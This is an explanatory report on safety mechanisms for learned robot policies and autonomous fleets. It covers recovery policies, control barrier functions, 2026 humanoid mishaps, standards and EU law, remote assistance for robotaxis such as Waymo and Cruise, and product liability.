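For many tasks nobody can calculate the recoverable set. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues replace both the calculation and the simple controller with learned ones. A task policy pursues the reward. A recovery policy tries only to avoid violating a constraint, such as a ban on hitting an obstacle. The switch uses a learned estimate of risk,

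$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_{\text{risk}}^t\, C(s_t)\right],$$

where $C(s_t)$ is 1 if the robot violates the constraint at step $t$, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. If the risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes violations further in the future count less. With a value of 0.8, a collision that is sure to happen in three steps has a risk of $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, and one that is sure to happen in six steps has a risk of 0.26. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over about five steps before the collision. A lower threshold gives the recovery policy more time but interrupts the task policy more often.

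The structure resembles the early aborts of Eysenbach and colleagues. The main addition is training the risk estimate on recorded violations before the robot starts practising, so the robot does not have to discover every danger by itself. In tests on six simulated tasks and on a real robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the method achieved a better balance between completed tasks and violations than five earlier methods.

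Recovery RL also stores each takeover with the action that the task policy proposed, rather than the one the recovery policy took, so the task policy can learn that some proposals lead to a takeover. A robot should learn to stay away from a real obstacle, whereas the agent in Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld was not supposed to learn from being stopped.

Recovery RL does not provide a proof of safety. Its risk estimate comes from a neural network, which can be wrong in the unfamiliar states that interruptions produce. The method can reduce violations during training, but it cannot replace a verified controller on a machine that could injure someone.

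### Limiting each command

A third approach leaves the policy in control and changes only the unsafe part of its commands. For example, a robot's speed towards a person, in metres per second, might be limited to twice the distance between them in metres. If the policy commands 1.5 metres per second when the person is 0.5 metres away, the system reduces the speed to 1.0 metres per second.

The general tool is a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The program allows only commands that satisfy

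$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$. Near the boundary, $h$ may shrink only slowly, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. Among the commands that pass, the program picks the one closest to the policy's:

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \lVert u' - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2.$$

In the example, $h$ is the distance $d$ and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. If the person stands still, $\dot h$ is minus the arm's speed, so the speed limit is $2d$. Starting from half a metre, the distance after $t$ seconds is at least $0.5\,e^{-2t}$ metres, so the arm slows down continuously and, in theory, never touches the person. An engineer would normally use $d$ minus a safety margin for $h$. With a margin of 30 centimetres, the limit at half a metre is 0.4 metres per second.

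The formula's guarantee holds only if its inputs are correct. If a frozen camera image shows the person a metre away when they are half a metre away, the program permits a speed of 2 metres per second instead of 1. Sensors mounted around the workspace can help when the arm blocks its own camera's view. According to Mint, the Philadelphia company Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine data from such sources.

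The program also needs a model of the robot's body and whatever it is holding. If the gripper is half a metre from the person but holds a pan whose handle sticks out 20 centimetres towards them, the distance that counts is 0.3 metres and the limit is 0.6 metres per second. The person's movement counts as well. If they walk towards the arm at 1.2 metres per second, the limit at half a metre is

$$2 \times 0.5 - 1.2 = -0.2,$$

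and the arm has to back away. Standing still would break the rule.

Finally, the motors must be strong enough to obey. Following the limit towards a stationary person requires braking at $\alpha v$, or 2 metres per second squared at a speed of 1 metre per second. Suppose a heavy pot reduces the arm's braking to half that. It then needs

$$\frac{1.0^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.5 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, which is the entire distance to the person. The engineer must include the weaker braking in the model, for instance by capping the speed at 0.5 metres per second whenever the arm carries something heavy.

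Even a correct limit can leave the task unfinished. If somebody stands in front of the dishwasher, the policy keeps sending commands to move forward and the program keeps blocking them. A cloned policy may also perform poorly under the limit, because its demonstrations are unlikely to include such slow movement.

### Public failures in 2026

Two accidents with humanoid robots at the August 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing drew wide attention. One robot fell onto its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs on the floor. Its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, according to NDTV (2026). Engineers tried to hold the robot down and appeared to have trouble switching it off. The Italian news agency Adnkronos also attributes the movements to a dead remote control. It reports that the other robot picked up too much speed in a running trial, could not stop or turn,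 and crashed into a barrier. Both accounts draw on videos that circulated on social media.

The other accident happened on 22 October in Hangzhou, one day after Unitree unveiled its H2-X humanoid. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the robot failed a side flip during a kung fu demonstration and lost part of a leg. Unitree had not commented publicly and did not answer the newspaper's questions. It intends the H2-X for security and emergency rescue work.

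The reports do not establish whether a learned policy was at fault in any of these cases. The thrashing in Beijing looks like what Wu and colleagues measured in simulation, where a policy trained only to copy motions kept driving the robot toward a pose it could not reach from the floor. A command that stayed active after the link failed, a faulty orientation sensor or a programming error could also cause similar thrashing. The broken leg in Hangzhou could have caused the bad landing or resulted from it.

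The Beijing case shows a problem with the stop, whatever caused the movements. A robot on its back can't fall, so cutting the power would probably have been safe. But a stop button on a remote control doesn't work if the connection is lost, and a person has to get past the robot's limbs to reach a switch on its body. A common precaution is to have the remote control send a signal many times a second and make the robot begin a controlled stop if the signal doesn't arrive. The reports don't indicate whether this robot had such a mechanism.

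In two other mishaps mentioned by Mint, one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no serious injury or death. This is only partly reassuring, because few of these robots work close to people yet.

### Standards and laws

Robot makers face a mixture of voluntary standards and binding law. In late 2026, the main documents stood as follows:

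| Document | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current edition from 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft |
| Six Chinese standards | Functions, performance and simulated testing of humanoids | Take effect on 1 April 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold or first used in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

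#### International standards

Part 1 of ISO 10218 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the applications and work cells that companies build around it. The 2025 edition incorporated the guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, which was previously a separate document.

Engineers rate safety functions such as an emergency stop by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A common requirement, performance level d in the standard ISO 13849-1, is a probability of less than one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a learned policy meets this requirement, a company would need to run it for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take one robot about 340 years. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but only if the policy and its surroundings stayed the same throughout. For a simple circuit, engineers can instead calculate reliability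 from the known failure rates of its parts. This is a strong practical reason to keep the emergency stop separate from the policy.

Robots that can fall over when they lose power need additional rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced. The definition covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The draft was in committee consultation in mid-2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

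Even when complete, the standard will not cover many of the robots that people are most likely to meet. It excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial settings, as well as robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as a showpiece steered entirely by remote control.

#### China's humanoid standards

The Chinese standards have five parts on technical requirements (general principles, perception, decision-making, motion control and manipulation) and one on simulated testing. The motion-control and manipulation parts are voluntary, according to the financial news site JRJ (2026).

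The most direct safety figure is a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second when a humanoid is close to people. *Beijing Daily* (2026) describes it as both a red line and a recommendation in an interview with E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. The center led the drafting of the motion-control part. Such a limit reduces the harm if a robot walks into someone, but it doesn't slow a fall, in which the head of the pole-like robot above would reach almost fifteen times that speed.

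Other figures concern the speed of the control loop. The robot must update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and compute whole-body movements within 20 milliseconds. At half a metre per second, it moves 1 centimetre in those 20 milliseconds. These requirements are for balance and movement and don't limit how long a VLA may take to notice that a cup is no longer there.

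The minimum success rate for grasping a rigid object with one arm is 90%. E Lei describes the figures as minimum requirements, but none of those he explains in the interview measures stopping distance or recovery from an interruption. However, safety and ethics are one of the six areas in a broader system of humanoid standards that an expert committee released in February, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026).

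#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is binding law. Its application becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). Several of its requirements for control systems concern interruptions directly:

- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
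- No moving part, and no object the machine is holding, may fall or be ejected.
- A failed or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The machine must not start unexpectedly, and restarting it after a stop generally requires a deliberate action at a control.

The first two can conflict, since the quickest way to stop an arm may also make it drop the pot. The last may be a problem for a humanoid that gets up by itself, although a fall alone may not count as a stop. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the regulation requires a design that comes as close to it as possible. A maker of humanoids might rely on this clause for falls.

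The regulation has further rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a category aimed at machine learning. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A machine must not change its own settings during learning if the change could create a hazard. For example, a robot that keeps learning in a kitchen could improve its grasp of a cup but not raise its own speed limit near people.

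Learned components that ensure safety functions face an extra hurdle. Their makers must have an independent body assess them, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law. The list reproduced by Parltrack includes machines with such systems built in. How much this affects a robot depends on what its learned parts do:

- A VLA that moves cups, inside limits that a conventional safety system enforces, probably doesn't trigger the requirement.
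- A learned detector that stops the arm when it recognises a person probably does.
- A learned policy that keeps a humanoid from falling on people is harder to classify. Balancing is part of the robot's ordinary work, but a failure increases the risk to anyone nearby.

The word "self-evolving" is also open to dispute. A narrow reading would cover only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude most current policies because their developers freeze them before use. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the word also covers frozen models because they evolved during training, but its interpretation has no official standing.

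A separate law, the EU's AI Act, was due to add requirements for high-risk AI in machines. In May 2026, negotiators agreed that the Act would not apply directly to machinery and that the European Commission could instead add health and safety requirements under machinery law (Mondaq, *The Council And Parliament Agree To Slim Down And Delay Parts*). The Council approved the package on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

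The Commission has until August 2028 to write the new requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that workers lack equivalent protection until then. This is partly right. The Machinery Regulation already requires limits on movement, records of safety decisions and, for learned safety components, independent assessment, but the AI Act also regulates training data. Those data largely determine whether a robot that relies on a learned detector stops for a person in a dim kitchen, or for one half hidden by its arm.

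## Rescues and remote help in deployed fleets

When a robot stops safely but can't resume by itself, a person has to help. The time this takes limits how many robots one person can look after.

### How much human time failures take

Suppose a robot does 60 tasks an hour, fails at 1% of them, and each rescue takes a person three minutes. It then needs

$$60 \times 0.01 \times 3 = 1.8$$

minutes of human time an hour, so one person could serve at most 33 robots. That person would be busy 99% of the time, and every failure that came during another rescue would have to wait. If failures come at random and every rescue takes exactly $s$ minutes, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

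$$W = \frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the person is busy. With 20 robots, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the wait is about two minutes. With 30 robots, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the formula gives 13.5 minutes. The second figure is somewhat too high, because a stopped robot makes no new mistakes, but the queue becomes a problem well before the fleet reaches 33.

If the robot resolves 30% of its failures itself, the help it needs falls to 1.26 minutes an hour and the limit rises to 47 robots. In Yu and Qiu's tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ recovered from about that share of its own errors. But a robot will probably resolve the easy failures first. If those would have taken a person only one minute each, and the average over all failures is still three minutes, the help needed falls only to 1.62 minutes an hour and the limit rises to 37 robots.

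The length of a rescue matters as much as the failure rate. If the helper has to travel and each rescue takes half an hour, the original robot needs 18 minutes of human time per hour, so one person can serve three such robots.

All these figures are for robots that fail independently. If a change in the hall's lighting stops all 20 robots at once, the last one waits 57 minutes for help. Self-recovery may not shorten the queue much, because robots that run the same policy are likely to get stuck in the same way.

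### Published figures from factories and homes

Public figures for learned robots rarely include everything this calculation needs. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, one of the more detailed accounts, describes 11 months of work by the company's humanoid at a plant in South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. Figure AI reports that it ran for more than 1,250 hours and handled more than 90,000 parts.

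The company did its own measuring and counted an intervention whenever a person had to pause or reset the robot. A person who straightened a part without pausing the robot would not count as intervening. The company's targets were zero interventions per shift and all three parts loaded correctly in more than 99% of cycles. The account does not give the results, so nobody outside the company can work out how much human time the robot needed.

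The two targets, a 99% success rate and zero interventions, are also hard to meet together. At 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, the robot completed about 24 three-part cycles an hour, or 240 in a ten-hour shift. A 99% success rate would leave two or three bad loads per shift. To reach zero interventions as well, the robot would have to correct those loads itself, or someone would have to correct them while it kept running.

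Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the pilot involved two robots. Fortune (2025) found that a Figure robot at the plant operated only during off-hours until some time in March 2025, so the 11 months probably include time away from live production. Figure AI mentions hand-eye coordination algorithms but does not say which parts of the controller were learned.

Physical Intelligence's figures for household tasks, from a 13-hour espresso run and a laundry test in a new home, are self-reported and give hours of operation instead of rescues per hour. After practice, its robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on most tasks. If a robot did 12 such tasks an hour, failed at 10% of them and needed 3 minutes of help per failure, it would need 3.6 minutes of help an hour, and one person in the same room could serve 16 robots. In separate homes, the owners would probably do the rescuing, and company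 statistics would omit that time unless somebody logged it.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxis have the longest public record of machines encountering unexpected events without a driver on board. They generally combine learned networks, which recognise other road users and predict their movements, with engineered rules and conventional software. Public accounts of incidents seldom identify which of these was at fault.

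Waymo, the largest American operator, employs people who respond to requests from its cars but don't watch any car continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends a request when it needs information, and its software can accept or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that also handles crashes could move a stopped car remotely.

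For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their cars request remote help, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo's staffing figures do put an upper limit on the average time agents spend helping per ride. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides, so the average can't exceed about 1.8 minutes. The true figure is probably much lower, since some agents must be free to answer new requests promptly.

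Remote agents can also give wrong advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

Some rescues require a person at the car. A Waymo car can't drive with a door open, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on *Washington Post* reporting, puts the pay at more than $20 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. One tow operator complained of spending ten minutes to an hour looking for the car because Waymo didn't share its exact location.

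### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and injured her severely, according to Fortune (2024).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes a subsystem that determined how the Cruise car responded after a collision. The car would pull out of traffic after many collisions and stay where it was after others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent, a consultancy hired by Cruise, found that the car responded wrongly because it failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and had its own position wrong (summarised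 in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape on a busy road, so the rule was reasonable for the crash the software had inferred. But the car had already stopped, and moving again caused the additional injury. A fallback that involves movement therefore needs evidence that the way is clear, including under the car, and the sensors that misread a crash are a poor source of it. The recall covered 950 copies of the software.

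Much of the technical detail comes from Cruise's side. Koopman (2024), an analysis by a Carnegie Mellon engineer, relies on an investigation that Cruise commissioned and whose technical part is redacted. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits by then. Cruise later acknowledged that one reason the regulator gave was the company's failure to disclose the dragging in a meeting the next morning. Cruise eventually ceased operations.

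### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

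Waymo gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Requests rose well above the usual number at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of lasting at least two minutes with the car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest.

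The count includes some stops in ordinary traffic and leaves out any shorter than two minutes, so it doesn't measure how many cars were stuck at dark signals. It also doesn't show how long the stops lasted. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes some of the long ones. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

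Waymo knew of two instances in which emergency workers had to move its cars. The city found at least four and considers that an undercount, because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". This seems largely right. Requesting confirmation is a cautious response when one traffic signal is out, and it had worked in smaller outages. But the blackout triggered requests from cars all over the affected area, and these used up the available remote help.

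Hiring more agents would solve only part of the problem. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and an agent can't advise a car that has lost its connection. The cars also blocked each other, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that somebody may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles every car separately.

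Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. Both changes address power cuts, but an earthquake could cause hundreds of cars to request help with a different problem at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such cases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

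### Similar failures in 2026

A fleet can also stop without any outside cause. More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan one evening in spring 2026, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out alone. Others were afraid to leave their cars because traffic was passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but a car stopped in a fast lane is not safe for the people inside.

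Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Waiting uses energy, so a robot that waits too long for help may end up needing a tow truck for a problem that an agent could have solved remotely.

In the November failures, by contrast, the cars kept going. Three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market (dates from Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or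 collisions.

Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and the November incidents happened despite its corrections. It issued another recall on 20 November, which also covers intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

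Remote help is weak protection against failures that a car doesn't detect. A car that doesn't recognise a road closure won't request help with it, and agents who only answer requests won't notice the problem. Few requests can therefore mean either that a fleet is doing well or that its cars aren't detecting their own mistakes.

### Where operators put robots that need help

An operator can make stopping safer by choosing where the robot works. Behind a fence, a robot that freezes or falls endangers nobody, and a technician can reach it within a minute or so. Agility's caged humanoids have both advantages. A fixed station, such as the welding fixture at BMW, also limits surprises because the parts arrive in much the same way every time.

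Low speed gives people and software more time to respond and reduces the harm if they don't. At half the speed, an arm has a quarter of the kinetic energy. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car, but only at up to 10 miles an hour. Light loads do less damage when they fall, and they make it easier for a humanoid to get up. In simulation, a humanoid got up far less often with a 20-kilogram load than with a 10-kilogram one.

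Freeways lack most of these protections. After the ban, Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, while its driverless cars continued to run on city streets. Traffic is slower there, but the blackout showed that a stopped car can still do harm by blocking other people.

A robot in a home works without a safety fence or an on-site technician. Remote staff could tell it which of two cups the owner meant, but they can't pick up a cup that has rolled under the dishwasher unless the robot's arm can reach it. Developers can still keep the robot slow and its loads light, but this leaves the heavier jobs to people.

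### Who bears the loss

Emergency workers carry out some rescues instead of the fleet's operator. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), city officials and Waymo agreed at a public hearing on the blackout that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars. The time firefighters spend on this work delays their help to the public.

In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, partly determines who is liable for injuries and damaged property. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the previous rules. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. Software counts as a product, so the developer of a learned policy can be liable as well as the company that built the robot arm.

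The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be hard with a policy of several billion parameters, but the directive makes it easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

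If a child bumps a kitchen robot and it drops a pot on a guest's foot, the court would ask whether the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. Bumps are foreseeable in a kitchen, so a robot that drops hot pots whenever someone touches it could well be defective. If it is, the manufacturer can't reduce the guest's compensation because of the child's part in the accident, though it could if the guest had carelessly caused the bump.

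A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence. Published tests of pushes, lost cameras and changed instructions make it harder to claim that such failures were undiscoverable. After the sale, the manufacturer also remains responsible for software updates under its control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Retraining the policy might count as a substantial modification.

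When a robot recovers imperfectly, the directive doesn't cover damage to the robot itself, damage to property used only for business, or purely financial losses such as an hour of lost production. A factory has to cover these losses in its contract with the supplier or bear them itself. The directive also doesn't compensate an owner for spending three minutes, several times a day, getting the robot going again.
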